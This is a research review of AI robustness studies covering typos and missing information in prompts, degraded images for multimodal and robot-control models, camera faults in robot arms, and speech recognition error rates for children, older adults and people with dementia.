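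The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt even when the final answer didn't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that models have more trouble acting on missing information than detecting it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers pushes models towards definite replies. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that common scoring methods reward guessing.

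Recall rose for both kinds of model, without many needless refusals, when a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) described when to abstain. The low scores therefore partly reflect the models' default behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions solve the underlying problem.

### The same facts spread over several messages

Users often supply a missing fact later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recover once they have that fact. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or database queries, into fragments. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one fragment per message.

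In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to get 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in later messages.

Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance was 90% with the complete instruction and 65% when it was split across messages. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, probably because it averages relative losses. Every model did worse with split instructions, and performance fell even with only two messages. As a control, the team gave the models all the fragments at once as a list, to check that the rewording hadn't caused the drop.

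By the end of a full conversation, the model has every fact it would have had in the complete instruction, so lost information can't explain the drop. Laban and colleagues attribute it to models writing long replies and proposing full solutions too early, which leads them to make assumptions about facts the user hasn't given yet. When the user later supplies those facts, the models rely too much on their earlier answers.

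For example, a model given Jay's speed and target but not the melting rate might answer 3 hours. When it is given the melting rate, it should start again and get 5 hours. Instead, it might correct its old answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them. That gives 4.2 hours, which is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

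The scoring supports this explanation. A conversation ended successfully as soon as any answer was correct, so wrong early guesses could lower the score only by making later answers worse.

The team also repeated the simulations to separate ability from consistency. The models' best runs were only slightly worse with split instructions, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew considerably. A model may therefore solve a problem in one conversation and fail on it in another. Users may get better results by starting a new chat with all the facts in one message than by correcting the old one.

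Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably harder, because their simulated user always ends up supplying every fact. But a real user might point out a mistake, which would give the model a reason to start again. The models were also not told to wait or ask for missing facts, and a developer could add that instruction.

### Complete test questions and incomplete real ones

How well a model handles flawed text matters when choosing one for legal advice. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) write that the legal benchmarks they know of give models facts that experts have already selected and put in order. People without a lawyer have to select and order the facts themselves. About three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one such person, according to figures they cite. They also cite a survey of federal judges and court clerks in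 which common problems included missing facts and important facts buried in a long story.

A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may describe the landlord's behaviour at length but leave out the date on the notice. A lawyer would ask for it. A benchmark question would already include the date, so a model could score well even if it would not ask for a missing one.

Lou and Shin argue that better benchmark scores could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. Models are improving on complete inputs, which lawyers can supply, but reasoning training may make models more likely to guess when a fact is missing. This is an inference from separate research on court filings and language models, and nobody has measured the effect.

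Lou and Shin ran a small experiment in which they added typos or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 law exam questions and tested three small OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed in places, but with 100 questions the standard error of a score near 50% is 5 percentage points. Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions from the results. They didn't remove any facts or use messages from real litigants, so the experiment doesn't test the part of their argument about missing information. Trials in which real people describe their medical symptoms to a chatbot come closer to testing it.

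### Whether reasoning models have solved the typo problem

Newer models handle ordinary typos in English well, but the problem isn't fully solved. The best evidence of progress is that GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on MMLU when a tenth of the words had typos. The strongest counterexample is GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model that Suresh and colleagues tested on MMLU with unlimited reasoning. With typos in only 5% of words, its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, which means about 55% more errors, even though most of its written reasoning showed signs that it had spotted the typos. Memorisation may have inflated the loss, because the team didn't also test this model on MMLU-CF.

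The two results are hard to compare because the experiments used different typos and different models. They suggest that a strong model will usually understand an English message with a few typos. There is much less reason to expect this of small models, such as those that run on a phone, or in languages like Bengali. Better reading comprehension can't correct a mistyped dose or date, so these errors remain dangerous with any model.

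Missing information now looks like the larger problem for strong models. Splitting an instruction over several messages lowered performance by 25 points on average, even though the models eventually received every fact, and some models almost never declined to answer medical questions that lacked necessary information. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may ask for missing information more often. But models still filled gaps in late 2025, when the leading ones that Asadi and colleagues tested described pictures nobody had sent.

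The comparison isn't exact, because none of these studies gave the same current model both misspelled and incomplete versions of the same questions. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, but it would need to count asking for the missing fact as a success.

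## Controlled experiments with degraded camera images, from recognition to robot control

For years, researchers mostly tested degraded images on classifiers, which choose one label for a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C made artificial distortions the standard test, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Blur was a particular weakness because it removes the fine texture that many classifiers rely on. Newer experiments test multimodal models, which answer questions about images, and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which use images to control a robot.

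### Which distortions hurt multimodal models most

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compares nine open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on pictures altered in 49 ways. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, the models answered 88% of questions correctly with clean pictures and about 41% with no picture. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for some of the changes. The first three figures are approximate, calculated from the share of the accuracy gained from having the picture that each change removed.

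| Change to the picture | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Upsampling, high severity | about 31 |
| Elastic warping, high severity | about 25 |
| Zoom blur, high severity | about 12 |
| Upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Grey instead of colour | 3.2 |
| Darkening, high severity | 1.6 |

How bad a distorted picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Severe darkening lowered performance by 1.6 points, whereas mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels as textured glass would, lowered it by 8.1. Of the 42 distortions with severity levels, only the three at the top of the table lowered performance more at their highest level than turning the picture upside down did. Even the worst fog, snow, rain, compression and blocked views therefore lowered it by no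 more than about 10 points on average.

Upsampling adds pixels to a picture, estimating their values from the existing ones. Apps often resize photos before a model receives them, so a developer's own software could degrade the model's results more than bad weather does.

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models cut a picture into small squares. Darkening preserves the pattern within each square, while warping and glass blur scramble it. They did not test this explanation. Oddly, mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur. The effect has several settings, such as how far the pixels move and how many times, so the levels may not form a meaningful order of strength.

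Some of the losses may not be errors, because the team kept the original questions and answers after altering the images. Mirroring an image changes the right answer to "Which side is the cup on?", and inverting its colours changes the right answer to "What colour is the car?", so a model that described the altered image correctly could lose points.

Averages hide differences between models. Under heavy shot noise, the graininess of photos taken in low light, Gemma lost 12.9 points but the Qwen models lost only 5.1. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, since the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also finds that multimodal models handle many common distortions fairly well, presumably because their training data include many of them, but that noise, blur and snow affect them more.

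A model can also seem robust because it hardly uses the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, including the picture raised accuracy by only 12 points on average. The smallest Qwen model scored about half a point higher with altered pictures than with clean ones. That difference is probably chance, but the model's stable score on this test is weak evidence of how well it interprets images.

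### Whether models admit that they can't see

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether models abstain when visual evidence is missing, using 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. In one video of each pair, a viewer can work out what will happen. In the other, a single change, such as something blocking the view, makes the outcome impossible to determine. A model scored well only if it answered the first kind correctly and abstained on the second. The best of 16 models scored just 0.292.

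The models' activations seemed to reflect whether a video was answerable. A simple classifier trained on them could separate answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations in one direction made the models abstain more, and the opposite push made them abstain less. Reasoning models showed a similar gap with unsolvable text problems. But Pramono and colleagues found that models detected impossible text questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence, so an assistant that asks sensible questions in a text chat may still guess about a photo.

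A model that abstains often may still abstain on the wrong questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about partly hidden scenes, measuring recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained) and precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified). No model scored above 55% on both. Given 100 unanswerable questions, a model with exactly 55% on both would answer 45 of them and abstain on 45 answerable ones.

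Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve this. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on pictures with increasing fog or murky water. The confidence a model stated in words was not a reliable warning, although in mild fog the probability it assigned to its answer still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A prompt could invite the model to abstain, but developers would have to tune the wording because it affects how often the model abstains.

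A model's internal probabilities can also be high when its answer is wrong. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six pictures in which three models denied visible objects or misread colours with a probability above 0.99. Their answers did not change when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is, but a rule that acts whenever the probability exceeds 95% would have acted on every one of these wrong answers.

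Distortion can also make a model less certain without changing its answer, as *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* found for some answers in tests of 13 models. If the probability of the right option falls from 90% to 40% and each of the other three options has 20%, the model is still marked correct, but a little more blur might change its answer.

### Artificial distortions and naturally bad pictures

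Almost all of these tests apply distortions with software. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared results on artificial weather with results on street scenes recorded in real bad weather. It tested segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Average performance on the two correlated strongly, so models that performed well in artificial weather usually performed well in real bad weather.

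This supports using artificial distortions to choose between models. It doesn't show how many errors a model will make, because the correlation can be strong even if real snow adds twice as many errors as artificial snow. The result is also only indirect evidence about multimodal models. A photo taken by someone with shaky hands may be blurred, badly framed and too dark at once, a mixture that weather scenes from a mounted camera don't contain.

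### How a bad image changes one movement

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a bowl. A fixed scene camera shows the whole table, and a wrist camera shows the area around the gripper.

The robot first moves its arm towards the cube. If the scene camera has been knocked 5 degrees to one side, a cube one metre away appears about 9 centimetres from its usual place. A controller that has learned to link image positions with arm positions will reach for the wrong spot. The wrist camera may let it correct the movement as the gripper gets closer.

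During the grasp, the wrist camera matters more. A smear on its lens covers the same part of every image, so moving closer doesn't uncover what is behind it. If the smear hides the edge of the cube, the gripper may close too early or to one side.

A few dead pixels matter little because each affects only one of the 256 positions in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A fault that blacks out whole rows matters more because it affects squares all over the picture. The controller may then open and close the gripper at the wrong moments and drop the cube on the way to the bowl.

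Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* how a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to states in which the controller no longer works. This is the compounding error that theory predicts.

### Seven kinds of disturbance in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* measures such effects in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers tested ten VLAs, which succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of undisturbed trials, and then changed one kind of condition at a time. The table gives the success rates. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses both cameras, but the team also trained a version without the wrist camera. π0 is a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

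| What changed | Mean of ten models | Range | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 76.5–97.6% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% | 0.3–66.4% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting position | 30.5% | 4.1–50.3% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Image noise, blur or fog | 50.8% | 12.2–79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 31.6–77.1% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
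| Lighting | 61.0% | 4.4–91.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 26.8–83.6% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Background textures | 67.5% | 14.5–92.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |

The paper's abstract says success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations". Several models, including π0, did fall that far, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 59.7% of trials with a changed viewpoint. "Modest" also understates some of the changes. The tests turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, which an accidental bump could do, but they also moved it up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene by 15 degrees or more. A robot with a fixed camera would rarely encounter the larger changes.

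The wrist camera seems to explain much of the robustness to viewpoint and lighting. It moves with the gripper, so its images don't change when the scene camera is moved. When the researchers blacked out only the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero.

The models had also learned where objects usually are. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table did little harm to five of the models, but moving the target object, as people often do in a real kitchen, lowered success considerably.

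*LIBERO-Plus* then tested OpenVLA-OFT with two disturbances at once. For example, if success were 90% in normal conditions and 60% with either disturbance alone, each disturbance would remove a third of the successes. If the two effects were independent, 40% should remain with both (60 × 60 / 90). The paper reports that success rates under combined disturbances were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts.

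That is compatible with *Modality Fault Lines*, in which combined losses were smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because the two studies compare their results against different predictions. Adding the two losses of 30 points predicts a success rate of 30%, while independence predicts 40%. An actual rate of 35% would be worse than independence predicts but better than the sum predicts.

### Why ignoring the instruction looks like robustness

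Rewording the instruction lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, less than any other change except new background textures. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 15.6 points. This could mean the models understood the new wording, so the researchers ran two more tests.

When OpenVLA-OFT was given no instruction, its success rate hardly changed on tasks that involve picking up a particular object. It did much worse only on long tasks with several steps. When it was asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually picked up the original object.

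A test of reworded instructions should include some changes that keep the meaning and some that alter it. A robot that always picks up the soup would pass a test that only rephrases requests for soup, even if they contained spelling mistakes or came from a badly garbled transcript. Stable performance is a strength only if the robot also changes its behaviour when the meaning changes.

The training tasks probably contributed to the model ignoring instructions. If a scene always came with the same instruction, the model could infer the task from the image alone. The evidence is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points when the wording changed, so it can't have ignored the instruction completely.

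### Faults in the camera and lens

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* tests faults that arise in the camera or on its lens. It evaluates π0.5, a successor to π0, and the smaller SmolVLA only in simulation, on ten long LIBERO tasks and the 50 tasks in the Meta-World collection.

| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
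|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 43% | 58% |
| Electronic noise | 87% | 13% | 27.6% |
| Water drops | 68% | 11% | 40% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 16% | 33% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 1% | 20% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 0% | 20.6% |

The headline fall from 90% to 2% comes from one model and one very severe fault, black lines covering half of every image. An operator who looked at the camera feed would notice the lines at once. Water drops are more likely in a kitchen and harder to spot, and they lowered π0.5's success rate by 22 percentage points.

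The same fault can affect one model far more than another. Noise lowered π0.5's success by only 3 points but cut SmolVLA's success on the LIBERO tasks from 43% to 13%. The black square hides the middle of the picture, where the objects usually are, so part of the loss it causes may be unavoidable. Noise leaves much more of the scene visible, and π0.5 still did well with it, so most of SmolVLA's loss from noise was probably avoidable.

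### Black images and frozen images

A camera can also stop working altogether. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T with a black image and with a frozen one, in which the controller keeps receiving the last picture from before the fault. The table shows π0.5's results on one group of LIBERO tasks when the fault began at the start of the task. The robot still received readings of its own position.

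| Fault | Success | Moved another object by more than 2 cm | Sustained force above 100 newtons | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen wrist-camera image was more dangerous than a black one. With a black image, the robot usually failed without disturbing much, but with a frozen image it pushed hard against something in more than a third of trials. Success rates alone would show that the robot did badly in both cases, but not that its failures with a frozen image could injure somebody.

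The danger grew over a few seconds after the wrist camera froze. For the first second, the robot moved in almost exactly the normal direction, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds, its direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. A likely reason is that most VLAs use only the current image. If the frozen image shows the gripper still far from the cube, the controller keeps moving the arm forward because the image never shows it arriving. A frozen image also looks normal, unlike a black one.

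The timing of the blackout also mattered. When the wrist camera went black only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 77.3% of trials. The blackout caused it to drop the object in 4.0% of trials, while a version trained without readings of the robot's position dropped it in 28.7%.

Suh and colleagues made the objects invisible to the wrist camera while the scene camera still showed them. Success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and to zero for GR00T, with or without position readings. The models did not make effective use of the scene camera's images.

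### Which fault to fix

When a robot fails in a dim, foggy room with a camera out of place, its operator needs to know what to fix. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, define the benefit of removing corruption $k$ as

$$\Delta_k = r(c) - r(c^{\setminus k}),$$

where $r(c)$ is the probability of failure with all the corruptions present and $r(c^{\setminus k})$ is the probability once $k$ is gone. If blur and fog together cause failure in 80% of trials and fog alone does so in 50%, removing the blur is worth 30 points.

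Directly measuring the benefit of removing a corruption means running the robot many times with and without it. The team instead trained a model to estimate the benefit from a single image and the instruction. The model represents the scene separately from the corruptions, with one block of numbers for each type of corruption. To estimate the benefit of removing fog, it sets the fog block to zero and predicts the risk again. The team trained it on 2,500 simulated trials for each of the two robot controllers tested, all with known corruptions and outcomes.

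When two faults are present, correcting only one can help little. OpenVLA failed in 85% of trials with altered lighting and in 96% with a moved camera. With both faults present, the estimated benefit was 4 percentage points for correcting only the lighting, 19 for correcting only the camera, and 86 for correcting both. The measured benefit of correcting both was 85 points. Either fault alone was usually enough to make the robot fail, so an operator who fixed only the lighting might wrongly conclude that it had not contributed to the failures.

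Identifying a corruption is also much easier than estimating its effect. The trained estimator recognised which corruptions were present 99% of the time. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, mostly recognised them too, but in trials with several corruptions their estimates of the effect were off by 24 to 31 points on average. The trained estimator was off by 10 points for OpenVLA and 6 for π0.5. The comparison favours the estimator, because the general models received only a few examples and had to rate each corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10. Still, they had no way to determine that a particular controller handles a distractor well but blur badly.

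The study doesn't quite establish what would have prevented a given failure. It gives estimates for single images, but the team checked them against average failure rates over ten tasks. An average benefit of 30 points doesn't show whether the robot would have succeeded in a particular case. The method also works only for kinds of corruption that were in its training data.

### Tests on physical robots

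Sobolewski and colleagues also ran 150 trials in which a real Franka arm, controlled by a version of π0.5, tried to put a cube in a bowl. Removing near-darkness lowered the failure rate by 96 percentage points, removing fog by 56, removing blur by 24 and removing an extra object by 4. The darkness and the extra object were real, but software added the fog and blur to the camera images.

Adding an extra object did no harm, which is consistent with *LIBERO-Plus*, where unfamiliar objects made little difference to several models. The darkness result looks much worse than the simulated lighting results, but near-darkness is far more extreme than a change in shadows or colour, and it removes information that no controller could recover. Blur was π0.5's main weakness in simulation, whereas fog did more harm than blur on the real arm. This is weak evidence that the results conflict, because the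 strengths of the fog and blur differed between the two settings.

Suh and colleagues repeated their camera-fault tests on a WidowX arm that had to place a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. π0.5 succeeded every time with working cameras and never with a black or frozen wrist camera, in line with the simulations. The scene camera mattered much less than in simulation. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials when that camera was black, compared with 28.9% across the simulated tasks, and in five of ten when it was frozen, compared with less than 10%.

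Ten trials are few, but nine successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The single real task may have been easier than the simulated ones. In two of the nine successful trials with the black scene camera, the robot also touched something it should not have. Frozen images brought the arm closer to its joint limits in simulation but did not do so consistently in the real trials, so the simulated figures for extreme joint movements may not carry over to other robots.

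Tests on physical robots support the finding that camera position matters, although the size of the effect depends on the task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained with images from several viewpoints succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials at a headphone-stand task when the camera was in a new position. The task requires precise alignment, and a new angle can make depth hard to judge. With the camera moved, the robot was more reliable at closing a laptop lid, which is large and has a hinge that guides the movement.

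Two other studies interrupted the cameras of physical robots to test remedies. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cut off the scene camera, the wrist camera or both during four tabletop tasks. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) intermittently removed all three camera views from a two-armed robot, but did not reproduce partly blocked views or the timing of particular sensor failures.

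All these physical trials concern ordinary cameras, and none disabled a depth camera or a touch sensor. A gripper with a working touch sensor might hold on to a cube when its wrist camera goes black, while one whose touch sensor is stuck at zero might keep squeezing. Camera trials alone can't show how often either would happen.

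## Comparisons of error rates for children, adults and older adults

AI systems can make errors on a clear, complete recording or image because of the age of the person in it. Researchers can't vary a speaker's age the way they can add a measured amount of echo to a sentence, so they compare different people, often from different collections of recordings. A gap between age groups can therefore also come from differences in microphone, task or dialect.

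### How voices change with age

The throat and mouth form a tube that is closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. If the tube had the same width throughout, it would resonate at the frequencies

$$F_n=\frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L},\qquad n=1,2,3,\dots$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, and $L$ is the length of the tube. For a man with a tube of 17 centimetres, this gives 500, 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500 hertz. For a small child with a tube of 12 centimetres, it gives about 710, 2,130, 3,540 and 4,960 hertz. Speakers change the shape of the tube to make different vowels, and recognisers identify vowels largely by these resonances. One of a child's vowels can therefore resemble a different vowel from an adult.

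In this example, a telephone line that removes all sound above 4,000 hertz keeps four of the man's resonances but only three of the child's, so it removes more from the child's voice.

Children also have higher-pitched voices. A man's vocal folds might vibrate 120 times a second and a child's 300 times. A voiced sound has energy mainly at multiples of this rate, which for the child are 300, 600, 900 hertz and so on. These wide gaps make it harder to locate a resonance at, say, 710 hertz precisely.

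A speech recogniser could adjust for higher pitch alone, but young children also pronounce the same word differently from one attempt to the next, restart sentences and use forms such as "I goed". A model that learned from adult sentences may replace what a child says with something an adult would say. *Can You Hear Me Now* (Shrivastava, Speights and Pathak) illustrates the danger with an imagined child who says "My chest hurts" and is transcribed as saying "My test works."

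Older adults' voices can become weaker, breathier, hoarser and shakier, and their speech slower. Speaking 6 decibels more quietly lowers the ratio of speech to noise as much as making an extractor fan 6 decibels louder. The assistant's software may also treat a long pause as the end of the user's speech and pass on half a sentence. These changes vary greatly between people of the same age, so age is a poor predictor of how clear someone's voice is.

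### Children's speech in WildASR

For WildASR, Tay and colleagues collected speech from children and older adults in English and Chinese. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese.

| System | English, children | English, 50 and over | Chinese, aged 3–5 | Chinese, aged 75–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.2% | 0.7% | 55.3% | 41.4% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 21.7% | 0.2% | 52.0% | 34.0% |
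| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1% | 1.8% | 58.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26.7% | 1.5% | 23.4% | 18.6% |
| Nova 2 | 27.4% | 2.9% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| Scribe V1 | 29.3% | 0.8% | 65.1% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 29.4% | 1.1% | 39.9% | 36.0% |
| Mean | 25.4% | 1.3% | 49.8% | 39.5% |

Even the best system had an error rate of 18.2% on English-speaking children. Good results on adults did not predict good results on children. GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 1.1% on English speakers aged 50 and over, but its error rate on children was 29.4%, the highest of the seven systems.

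Background noise probably doesn't explain much of this, because the team removed noisy recordings of children and checked the transcripts by hand. The English set has only 300 recordings, and the number of children matters more than the number of recordings, as the sample-size calculation for robustness tests showed. Still, all seven systems had error rates far above the 4.1% they averaged on ordinary read English sentences, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

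The much higher error rates for Chinese than for English don't show that Chinese-speaking children are harder to understand, because the Chinese speakers were all between 3 and 5 and the two languages use different units of error. Error rates for the Chinese-speaking children also varied widely by system. Qwen2-Audio's was 23.4%, while the other six ranged from 39.9% to 65.1%. Tay and colleagues think Qwen2-Audio was trained on more varied Chinese speech.

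The children's and adults' recordings in WildASR come from different collections, so differences between the recordings could explain some of the gap. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing children and adults who were talking to each other in the same room. The error rate was markedly higher for the children in both sets of conversations it used, one of which came from autism assessments. A larger version of Whisper made fewer errors than a smaller one for both children and adults. The comparison is still imperfect, because children and adults say different things and may sit at different distances from the microphone.

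Speech recognition errors fall quickly as children get older. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, an overview of earlier research, cites a 2020 study with error rates of about 34% at ages 4 to 6, 18% at ages 6 to 10 and 11% at ages 11 to 12. A 2022 study found rates of 35%, 21% and 13% for similar age bands. The recognisers in these studies are old, so the error rates are out of date, but the trend within each study is still informative. A product that works for 11-year-olds may fail for younger children, and a single error rate for "children" depends heavily on how many of them are very young.

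Recognisers also make fewer errors when children read aloud than when they play, tell stories or answer interview questions, according to The Learning Agency. Recognising speech is therefore easier for a homework app that listens to a child reading a known text than for a kitchen speaker that has to follow whatever the child says.

### Real and synthetic children

Recording children is slow and raises privacy concerns, so developers may want to test on synthetic speech instead. Tay and colleagues checked how well this works by running the transcripts of their recordings of children speaking English through Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech program. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children saying the same words.

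A developer who relied on the synthetic test would expect about one wrong word in 27 but get more than one in five. Tay and colleagues listened to the synthetic samples and found that the samples imitated broad features of a child's voice, such as pitch, but lacked real children's hesitations and unstable articulation.

The result also helps explain why children's speech is hard to recognise. *ChildVox* (2026) mentions recent work that divides children's recognition errors among physiological, cognitive and environmental causes. The synthetic and real recordings had the same words in the same order, so children's vocabulary and grammar can't account for the 18-point difference. Higher pitch can't account for much of it either, if the synthetic voices imitated it well. The remaining possible causes are children's pronunciation and timing, and the rooms and microphones, which the synthetic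 recordings didn't reproduce. The experiment can't separate these two causes, and figures are reported for only one recogniser.

### Why the results for older adults conflict

The WildASR averages for older adults were 1.3% in English and 39.5% in Chinese. The two groups have little in common, so these figures don't show that age has no effect on English speakers and a large one on Chinese speakers.

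The English speakers were 50 or over, so many could have been working adults with no noticeable change in their voices, while the Chinese speakers were between 75 and 85.

The English recordings also seem to have been unusually easy. The seven systems averaged 4.1% on ordinary read English, so they did better on the older speakers than on speakers in general. The most likely explanation is how the recordings were selected. They come from GLOBE, a collection for training synthetic voices. Wang, Song and Jha (2024, *GLOBE*) built its first release from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. They removed noisy clips and clips with a pause of more than 0.93 seconds, then transcribed everything with Whisper and dropped any clip whose transcript differed from the text by more than one word.

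This procedure discards the speakers a recogniser transcribes least accurately. Suppose 100 older volunteers each read one ten-word sentence, and Whisper makes no errors on 80 recordings and five errors on each of the other 20. The true error rate is 100 wrong words out of 1,000, or 10%. After the filter removes those 20 recordings, the measured rate is zero. Whisper's rate of 0.2% on WildASR's older English speakers may therefore reflect the filter more than its accuracy on older adults' speech. Cutting long pauses also removes a typical feature of older people's speech.

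The selected clips were cleaner. When Wang and colleagues tested a different recogniser on speakers of all ages, its error rate was 7.3% on a sample from Common Voice and 3.9% on one from GLOBE. They also used a model to fill in missing ages, so some age labels may be predictions, although the model was more than 99% accurate in their test. WildASR used the third version of GLOBE, which may have been made somewhat differently.

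The Chinese recordings were much closer to daily life. For *SeniorTalk*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary phones to record 202 people talking in pairs about subjects such as health, pets and retirement, in quiet rooms at care facilities for older people. Spontaneous speech is harder to transcribe than read speech, but that probably doesn't fully explain the high error rate. The same seven systems had an average error rate of 39.5% on the older speakers and 14.6% on the ordinary Chinese conversations in WildASR. Those conversations come from another collection, so the 25-point difference only roughly indicates the combined effect of age, accent and recording conditions.

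The older speakers could be understood, however. Chen and colleagues tested several recognisers on the same recordings without adapting them first. Whisper's large version got 57.7% of characters wrong, while Paraformer, a much smaller model, got 14.9% wrong, so at least 42.8 percentage points of Whisper's error were avoidable. Paraformer's developers trained it on 60,000 hours of Chinese speech, which Chen and colleagues believe included a wide range of accents and ages. The training data isn't public, so outsiders can't check which of these mattered.

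The wording of the prompt also affects the error rate, though less than it did for Chinese children. Across Tay and colleagues' ten wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on the older Chinese speakers had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two systems could come from the prompt.

For both languages, WildASR lacks a matched group of younger adults who said similar things in the same rooms. It can therefore show that some older people get very poor transcripts, but not how much of the error is due to their age.

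### Voice commands from people with dementia

Comparing older adults with each other avoids some of these problems. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading the same commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light." The study's error rates are averages.

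| Group | People | Average age | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cognitive impairment | 30 | 70.9 | about 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72.2 | about 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 77.8 | 32% |

The recordings came from the Alexa app, but Cohn and colleagues transcribed them with the small and medium versions of Whisper, so the results don't show how often Alexa misrecognises people with dementia. They chose these versions because they run on a laptop, which keeps health data private. The medium version made fewer errors than the small one, and the improvement was largest for people with dementia, so an even larger recogniser might narrow the gap further.

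An error rate of 32% means about two wrong words in a six-word command. The gap was widest for commands that control devices or play music, possibly in part because many of them are very short. Someone who has trouble getting out of bed may depend on such a command to turn off the light.

People in the dementia group were about seven years older than those without impairment, so age could have caused the difference. Dementia still had a clear effect in a statistical model that controlled for age, gender, education and other characteristics, while age had no significant effect of its own. This suggests that among older people, cognitive health matters more than a few extra years. The study had no young or middle-aged speakers, so age could still matter across a wider range.

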